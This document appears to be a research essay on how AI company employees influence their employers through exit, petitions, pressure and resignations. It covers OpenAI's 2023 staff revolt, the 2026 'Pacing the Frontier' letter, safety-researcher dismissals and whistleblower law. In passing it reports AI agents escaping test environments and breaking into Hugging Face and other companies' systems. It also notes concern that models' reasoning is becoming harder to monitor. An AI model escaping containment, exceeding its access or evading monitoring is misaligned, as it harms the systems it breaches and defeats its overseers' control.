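The absence of a premium is just as hard to interpret. In the invented example, 20 of the 120 qualified people can refuse without affecting anyone's pay. Wages depend on how many willing people remain and on what it costs employers to provide what workers want, so even strong preferences may not affect them. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives the example of men who want coffee in the break room and women who want tea. If both cost the employer the same, the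 difference in taste doesn't affect the gap between men's and women's pay.

A premium can also change who works at the company. The people most willing to take the money tend to be those who mind the harm least. If they dominate the staff, fewer people will be left to object to the next bad decision. Hirschman worried that exit could have this effect.

### How scarce AI researchers are

The pool of AI researchers is small. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The count may be too low, but only a fraction of these people can lead work on the most capable models.

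Pay reflects the shortage. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, top compensation had reached about $500,000 by 2017, and packages for leading software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. By the start of 2026, OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees take ownership of their stock options sooner. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after researchers received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

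The table combines Zeki's figures with an older measure from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* defines this measure as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later.

| Company | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Still there after two years |
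|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

The hiring ratios partly measure growth, since a company that doubles in size every year will hire many people for each one it loses. Combined with the growth rates, the ratios suggest that Anthropic loses about 7% of its starting staff in a year and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough because the ratios and growth rates cover different periods, but OpenAI clearly loses a lot of people and still grows very fast.

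Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures has fallen most sharply. In the second quarter of 2023, the company hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, six times its recent rate. In the summer of 2026 it lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, but it is still hiring more people than it loses. Losing famous researchers doesn't necessarily leave a company short of staff, though it may leave it short of particular skills.

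Most of those who leave keep building frontier AI. Over the past year, 25% of DeepMind's departing researchers and engineers went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% of these exits strengthened a direct competitor. This makes departures more damaging to the company that loses the staff, but the industry as a whole keeps most of their labour.

Safety was also not the main reason people left. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had yet to go public. The head of Zeki also pointed to DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing research. That last reason suggests that researchers will leave an employer whose practices they dislike, though the practice in this case was a restriction on their own work.

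It is unclear whether a reputation for safety lets an AI company pay less. Anthropic kept more of its staff than Meta without matching Meta's biggest offers, according to TechRepublic. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic in 2025 as to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was about eleven to one. But DeepMind kept nearly as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did, and the data can't separate the appeal of Anthropic's reputation for safety from that of a fast-growing start-up whose shares might make its staff rich.

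### When the missing person works on safety

Capabilities researchers, who make models more able, have the most leverage because they are scarce. If several leave, the next model may be late or perform worse than a competitor's, and managers will notice quickly. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to keep top research talent.

Safety staff may be just as hard to replace and still have less power. If each safety researcher finds ten serious faults a year, as in the earlier example, a team left 20 people short would miss 200. But the company would save 20 salaries and might release its next model sooner, because fewer people would be asking for more tests. A manager who sees little value in the team may not mind the departures.

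Replaceability can mean that someone else could do the work as well, or that the company would suffer enough without the work to look for that person. People often confuse the two. A safety researcher's exit does the most harm to safety when nobody else could do the work as well and the company wouldn't suffer enough to look for a replacement. The threat to leave is also weakest in that case.

A company has more to lose from safety staff leaving if customers or regulators demand the tests they run, if their work also improves the product, or if capabilities researchers care how they are treated. Ten safety researchers have more bargaining power if their departure would lead three leading model builders to quit, because the builders are also hard to replace. The safety researchers would need to win the builders' support before any dispute, because managers respond to the people they expect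 to lose.

Capabilities researchers who refuse to work can delay the dangerous systems they worry about, provided nobody equally good replaces them. When safety researchers refuse, they withhold protection against those systems but leave the systems in place. The closest equivalent for investors is refusing to pay for a polluter's new filters while other people keep buying its shares.

AI's growing share of research work could weaken both groups. In the invented example, if AI tools raise the share of the job a substitute can do from 60% to 95%, the work lost to 40 refusals falls from eight researchers' worth to one. Companies are hiring people to develop this kind of AI. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines left in the summer of 2026 and was reported days later to be rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that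 help improve later ones.

The tools could also increase the leverage of the few people who direct them. A company may find it harder to lose a researcher whose judgement guides thousands of AI agents than one who writes code alone. The enormous pay packages are consistent with this, although they are weak evidence about the prospects of ordinary researchers. Leverage will probably become concentrated in fewer people before it disappears, if it does.

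Safety staff could also become easier to replace, because a company could use AI to run its tests and write its safety reports, and keep only a handful of people to sign them. Someone would still have to check that the AI is trustworthy. A company that wants an honest answer will need independent-minded people for that, but one that mainly wants a report may not. Staff whose influence depends on being hard to replace therefore have a reason to use it early.

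### The threat to leave OpenAI in November 2023

The clearest case of collective exit at an AI company was a threat that staff never had to carry out. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine.

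The letter, quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), said that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees, and that the signatories would leave "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new independent directors, and reinstated Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had reportedly organised Altman's dismissal and now regretted it, also signed.

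The board did not give in at once. According to the letter, it had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). A board that believes this is hard to threaten, because it is prepared to accept the worst that staff can do. But Noam Brown, a research scientist, warned that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Altman was back in charge by 24 November (Hetzner, 2023).

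South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors, as well as staff, were trying to bring Altman back, and that Microsoft had signalled it would not oppose this. Nobody can say what either group would have achieved alone, but the staff's threat was probably essential because carrying it out would have left the board with almost nothing to run.

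The letter's most obvious strength was the number of people who signed it. In the invented example, the first 20 people to refuse achieve nothing, and the first few dozen to leave a large company with a queue of applicants would also achieve nothing. But no company can replace 97% of its staff in a week. That share is also well above the 80% or more of investors that Berk and van Binsbergen think would have to divest to have a significant effect, and it is much easier to reach among 770 colleagues than among millions of shareholders.

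Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because employees could leave without giving up their income, their colleagues or their kind of work. An employee thinking of resigning alone, with rent to pay and stock options to lose, is in a much weaker position.

The demand was also clear. The board could meet it in a day, everybody would know whether it had, and the staff plainly preferred to stay if it did. This avoids the problem Edmans and colleagues found with divestment, where managers don't reform because they doubt investors will return. A demand to "take safety more seriously" has none of these advantages, since the company can always say it has complied. A demand to let an outside evaluator test a particular model before its release would be much easier to check.

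Employees who are unsure whether their colleagues would leave with them could each pledge to resign only if, say, 40 others in the same department made the same pledge. Nobody would then have to resign first and risk leaving alone. The pledge still carries risks, because managers may learn who signed and may offer the most valuable signatories more money to withdraw. The laboratory participants who refused dishonest work kept refusing while others earned more, but the sums were a few francs, and an AI researcher may be giving up millions of dollars.

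OpenAI's staff used their power to restore a chief executive and remove directors who had tried to control him. A threat of collective exit serves whatever aims the staff making it have, and it can defeat a board that is trying to restrain a company as easily as one that is neglecting safety. A similar threat in favour of slower development would also be harder to carry out. Employers that can hire 700 AI researchers at once usually want them to build AI quickly, so staff who left might have to accept lower pay, different work or a long wait for another job.

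## What staff have changed from inside AI companies

OpenAI employees' threat to quit in 2023 worked against the board because almost everyone at the company joined it. Most attempts by AI staff to change their employer involve far fewer people and no threat to leave. Staff sign letters, question executives in meetings, argue on internal message boards and give money to politicians their bosses oppose. Their companies have often later done something close to what they wanted. But there is no comparison group, as there was in Heeb and Kölbel's letter experiment, to show what the companies would have done anyway, so judging the staff's influence in each case means looking at what else was pushing the company the same way.

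### Two older cases at Google and OpenAI

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told staff that it would let the contract expire in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

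This is about as clear a success as AI staff have had. They made a specific request, and Google granted most of it within weeks, even though its managers had been hoping for more military work. But the contract was tiny for a company of Google's size, so giving it up cost Google little. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles.

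OpenAI made its safety researchers a far more expensive promise, which it reportedly did not keep. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. People familiar with the team's work later told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it close to a fifth. The company dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

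Computing power is what an AI company can least spare, because chips used by a safety team are unavailable for training or running products. OpenAI's promise of computing power also gave no yearly amounts, so outsiders could not tell when the company had broken it. The vaguer bank policies on coal had the same weakness.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement to the American government. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. Society might need more time, they argued, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

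Reports of the number of signatures differ because people kept signing. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatures on the day of publication. The next day the letter's website showed 1,171, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave the number as 1,224. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August.

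These are large numbers for a petition but small shares of the workforce. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough calculation from the first evening, based on headcounts estimated from LinkedIn, that put the signers at about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of those who didn't sign work in sales or administration, and a far larger share of the best-known researchers signed. Even so, the overall shares were far below those behind the near-unanimous threat of 2023.

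OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within a day. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government. These endorsements may not show that staff changed the companies' positions, because many of the people in charge had signed the letter themselves, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic also said that its own research, published in June, had led it to the same view.

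A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said soon afterwards that the world might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody can say how much of his statement was due to the letter and how much to the break-in.

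The letter also asked nothing of the companies. Mowshowitz thinks this was shrewd, because people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether its development should slow down now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Both may be right, since the letter's mildness attracted signatures but also made it easy for the companies to endorse.

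A better argument for the letter is that a common approach would avoid the problem of rivals. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. An OpenAI researcher who privately wants a slowdown now knows that hundreds of colleagues, and senior people at competing companies, want at least to prepare for one. That may make later requests easier, though it is too early to tell. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Whether they do would be a better test of what their endorsements mean.

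### OpenAI's president and the super PAC

Leading the Future is a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). They had given $25 million by the time OpenAI's staff began to object.

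At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's connection to Leading the Future, one of them told the newsletter Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates who favour regulation (Inc., 2026). Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI workers' donations lined up with those of Anthropic, their main competitor. The donations were far smaller than the nearly $76 million Leading the Future had raised, but they put the disagreement on the public record.

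OpenAI first responded on 1 June, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for it. It also criticised groups that disguise paid campaigns as grassroots ones. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had given employees a preview of the post.

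Staff very probably prompted this statement, since they had asked for exactly this clarification only weeks earlier. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that employees could now show it to congressional aides.

The statement may not have been complete. Transformer points out that OpenAI did not mention Lehane's advice on setting up the super PAC. In early May the head of Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, had told the newsletter that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money, and OpenAI says Lehane has no current involvement. Employees had won a public position they could hold the company to, but they had no way to check the facts behind it.

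On 30 September, the New York Times reported that Brockman would not give the remaining $25 million. Lovely credits employees with forcing the change, based on internal messages. Other people had also objected, and the summer's security incidents had made it more awkward for an OpenAI executive to pay for a campaign against regulation. The election was also only five weeks away. Staff pressure was probably an important cause, since researchers had criticised the group openly and are hard to replace, but there is no way to know whether Brockman would have paid without it.

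The decision had a limited effect on the election. The Brockmans' first $25 million was already in the campaign, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each contributed the same amount. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Leading the Future was still spending millions three weeks later to elect opponents of AI restrictions.

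### State laws in Illinois and California

OpenAI changed its position on legislation at about the same time. In the spring of 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees told the global affairs team that they were disappointed. Transformer reports that within weeks OpenAI had dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, which requires more transparency from AI companies. OpenAI also suggested that SB 315, together with existing laws in New York and California, could set the standard for federal law.

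Later in the year OpenAI backed a California bill on independent audits, though only "at the 11th hour", according to Curi. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

The Illinois reversal is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI abandoned its position soon after staff complained about it. But the company also had commercial reasons to change. Curi's sources say that AI companies have come to see some regulation as inevitable and now try to shape it. A company that expects several states to pass laws would prefer similar ones, particularly if they resemble rules it already follows. In California, the summer's incidents had also strengthened the case for audits. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, called the reports of AI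 agents hacking companies a "warning shot".

OpenAI's own explanation barely mentions staff. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. A person close to the Trump administration complained instead that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

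All of these sources have reasons to distort the truth. Employees may want credit, and OpenAI would invite more pressure by admitting that pressure works. The person close to the administration apparently wanted a different policy and may have found researchers convenient to blame. The complaint is still some evidence that researchers had influence, since people seldom complain about influence that doesn't exist, but it is one anonymous remark.

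The accounts are also partly compatible. Executives learn about their technology largely from the staff who build and test it. If a researcher shows that a model can break into other companies' computers, and OpenAI then supports independent audits, OpenAI's claim that it followed the evidence and the researcher's claim to have changed the company's position can both be true. The remaining dispute is whether OpenAI would have acted on the same test results if nobody inside had objected to its politics.

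Staff influence can also have a drawback. Policymakers told Curi that they were frustrated by companies that oppose a proposal and later support it. An AI company that keeps changing its position may lose some of its influence over legislation, including the legislation its safety staff want.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's limits in an open letter (Awesome Capital, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The Pentagon was trying to get both companies to accept what Anthropic had rejected.

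The signatories argued that the government was playing the companies against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The same problem discourages a single company from slowing down, and the letter was an attempt to solve it without the executives. It was a partial success at best. Within days, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The staff letter may have influenced those terms, or OpenAI may have been reluctant to look worse than its competitor.

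Researchers at Anthropic later complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to Curi. She does not say what they objected to or whether the terms changed. Anthropic's leaders had set the original limits, so the dispute is poor evidence that staff can influence executives who disagree with them. It does suggest that staff can make it harder for executives to back away from a position they have already taken, which may be an easier task.

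### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, the day after the report about Brockman's donation, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on subjects that executives publicly called important. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter popularised. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it for misbehaviour.

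OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

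The researchers gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job and the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation. According to the letter, Balesni had kept managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By the researchers' account, Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

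Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. An AI company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and three people who care deeply about safety can still break a confidentiality rule. But Korbak and colleagues argue that, whoever is right, if employees think conduct that was normal in September became grounds for dismissal in October, they will have to guess what is allowed, and cautious people will avoid anything that might not be.

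The three researchers say that this has already made former colleagues afraid to speak. So far the evidence for a chilling effect comes mainly from them, and they have an obvious interest in the question and no longer work at OpenAI. Better evidence would be hard to get, because frightened employees do not usually tell reporters about their fear. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo as well as a public statement, which suggests that it was at least concerned about how the remaining staff would react.

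The researchers asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September commitment to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also asked it to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The last request would take little effort to grant, and compliance would be easy to check. Clear rules would also help OpenAI if its complaint is that people broke them.

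### What the law protects

In 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the employees was legal.

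California has since dealt with part of this through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the leading American ones. These companies may not punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what is being done.

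The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and most of the researchers who make models more capable. Those researchers can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

The Act also limits protection to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists, independent evaluators or researchers at other companies. So even if Korbak lost his job only for talking to METR, SB 53 would probably not have protected those conversations.

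The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A researcher may think it reckless for a company to cut its safety testing from six weeks to three, yet be unable to connect the cut to a particular disaster. The cut might still violate the Act if the company's published safety framework promised six weeks, but the researcher has much less to report if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

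New York's labour law covers more people, including contractors and former employees, and protects those who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety to managers or public bodies. It too offers little protection to someone who goes to the press. Federal law protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as misleading investors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would protect AI staff specifically.

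European law protects whistleblowers more broadly in some respects. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act. They protect contractors and former staff as well as employees, and allow people to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But they protect only reports of suspected violations of the law, and most frontier AI researchers work in the United States or Britain.

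None of these laws protects an employee who argues only that the company should be more careful than the law requires. Most of the cases above involved that kind of argument. Staff who argue this way rely instead on their value to the company, their colleagues' support and their managers' patience.

### Public positions, and decisions about models

Almost all of these successes concern what a company says, whom its leaders fund or which laws it supports. There is reasonably good evidence that staff helped bring about OpenAI's June statement and its reversal in Illinois, and somewhat weaker evidence that they helped get the donation cancelled. There is far less evidence that organised staff pressure has changed what a company trains, how long it tests a model or when it releases one.

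The clearest recent decision about training came from OpenAI, where Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported. Safety staff investigated the break-in, and their findings may have affected how long the pause lasted or what changed before training resumed, but nobody has reported that they demanded the pause.

In the known cases where staff wanted something that required a lot from the company, they have had less success. The Superalignment team did not get its computing power. Korbak and colleagues say that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, although their job included preventing this and they believed senior people at OpenAI supported that work. Altman's commitment to outside evaluators could be an important change in how the company tests its models, but he made it after a serious incident, and the dismissed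 researchers were already worried that OpenAI would retreat from it.

Some of this difference arises because a petition with a thousand names makes the news, while outsiders don't hear about a researcher who persuades a manager to delay a model by two weeks. The company may prefer not to publicize the fault that caused the delay. Safety staff also affect releases through their ordinary work, whenever they find a problem and somebody fixes it. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that staff have no influence over release decisions.

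But there is another reason to expect staff to have less influence there. Investors get less when they ask for something expensive. A blog post costs an AI company almost nothing, but a month's delay may cost it a great deal, so staff would probably find the delay harder to win.

Influence over public positions can still matter more than it seems. A state law applies to every company that operates there, including those whose staff would never dare to ask for it. If OpenAI's employees made SB 315 more likely to pass, they may have changed the conduct of several companies, whereas a researcher who wins an extra month of testing at OpenAI changes only what OpenAI does.

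### Almost no cases from laggards

All of the cases above come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three leaders in the current ratings. So did 93% of the signatures on the first day's list for "Pacing the Frontier". Another 62 came from Meta. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the one company conspicuously missing.

This may be because speaking up does not work at laggards, or because they employ few people who would try, those people fear the consequences more, or reporters have fewer contacts there. Meta's enforcement of its non-disparagement agreement would discourage staff from describing even a success. A new safety researcher could make a large difference if the problem is a shortage of people willing to speak, but might achieve nothing if the problem is that managers will not listen.

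Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, where employees and executives have disagreed in public and a change of position is easy to see. At Anthropic, executives have often already held the staff's view or signed the same letter. Some employees there have also dissented openly, as when several endorsed criticisms made by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, in September. But when staff and executives mostly agree, it is very hard to tell whether the staff persuaded anyone or chose an employer that already shared their views.

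## What resignations from AI companies have achieved

Many staff who could not change an AI company from inside have left it. A resignation can matter in four ways. The company loses the person's work. Outsiders and former colleagues may take the departure as a sign that something is wrong, especially if the person says publicly what it is. The person's next work may make AI safer or more dangerous. And the people who remain may become more or less likely to object to the next bad decision.

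People who disagree about whether a resignation did any good are often thinking of different effects. A researcher who quietly joins a competitor deprives the company of some work but tells the public nothing. Someone who announces their resignation in a magazine essay may inform the public a great deal while barely slowing the company down.

### The work a company loses

When one person leaves, the lost work is usually the smallest effect, because the leading AI companies hire more people than they lose.

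Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is a good example. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, very little of it at Anthropic. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites a report that Coxon joined in July. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer said Coxon had been there six weeks. Anthropic is unlikely to have depended on someone so new. Coxon's research also made models more capable, so losing it is a small gain in the view of anyone who thinks AI companies are moving too fast.

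The calculation is different for safety staff. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, had helped draft its preparedness framework (its policy on catastrophic risks) and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). After three and a half years, he was already one of the company's longest-serving employees. Somebody else can write the next report, but at first they probably won't know as much about what went wrong in the previous 12.

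### The exit that created Anthropic

In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, promising to put safety first. Their departure has had larger effects than any other exit by AI staff, and it is also the hardest to judge.

Anthropic now has the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, both overall and for governance. It also gave worried OpenAI staff another place to work, which makes their threats to leave more believable, much as Microsoft's offer did in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a company which competes successfully while acting safely will lead the rest of the industry to do the same. Most frontier companies now publish safety frameworks, which gives his argument some support. But all three leading companies have since weakened or dropped promises to pause, so companies can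 also lower each other's standards.

Unlike most investors who sell coal shares, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and then built the same kind of business. Anthropic trains frontier models, sells them to businesses and governments, and competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers, which gives each company another reason to hurry. Some of Anthropic's own staff describe the result as a trap. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

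Anthropic's caution has not prevented safety incidents either. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 both companies announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

Whether the founders' exit did more good than harm depends mainly on how much it sped up AI development. If frontier AI would have arrived at about the same time without Anthropic, a fairly careful company now holds a position that a less careful one might have held. If competition between the two companies led to dangerous systems a year or more sooner, better safety practices at one of them may not make up for the lost time. It also depends on what the founders could have done by staying at OpenAI. They might have become its leaders, or lost one argument after another, as the Superalignment team seems to have done later.

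### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led that team, left OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024. Leike had first tried to change the company from within. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with its leaders about its priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", according to Fortune (2024).

More resignations followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, said that by August the company had lost much of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks). Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left, including a co-founder, John Schulman. The list does not show how many of them left over safety, and some continued their research at other companies, as Leike did at Anthropic.

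As a protest about priorities, these departures achieved little that outsiders could see. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team instead of giving it the computing power it had been promised. Kokotajlo's departure, however, led to a change in OpenAI's exit agreements. Since 2019 or earlier, the company had required people who left to sign a lifetime promise not to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign, accepting that risk, and later gave details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. Piper's report appeared the day after Leike's post, and OpenAI soon dropped the terms.

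This is probably the clearest case of a resignation changing an AI company's conduct. The practice had lasted at least five years and ended soon after it was exposed, with no other obvious cause. Like the requests investors have found to succeed, the demand was specific, easy for the company to meet, and easy for anyone to check. The agreements were also very hard to defend to future recruits, who would expect to leave one day.

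The concession was valuable because it let former employees criticise the company without risking their savings. Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement, so a researcher who leaves over safety may be unable to say so publicly.

### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces in full. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed they must build such AI first because nobody else would act responsibly.

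Senior researchers still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

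People who resigned earlier had given similar warnings but reached far fewer people. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for Leike's in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, got about 1 million. One person can view a post many times, but the 28-fold difference between Coxon and Leike is too large to be explained by how views are counted.

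paddo attributes the gap to the endorsements, and this is plausible. A stranger reading Coxon's posts could reasonably wonder whether someone so new to Anthropic knew what its staff believed. Hubinger's reply answered that question in a way that Coxon could not. Hirschman noticed that people who leave sometimes embolden those who stay, and here the effect was unusually direct. Hubinger and Marks were replying to a resignation, and their replies carried more weight because they had not resigned.

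The publicity was also partly planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, according to paddo, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, describes what looked like a coordinated effort by people with a shared ideology. Planning helps explain how the message spread, but it doesn't affect whether the message was true. Coxon may also have given up money by resigning, since he reportedly left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

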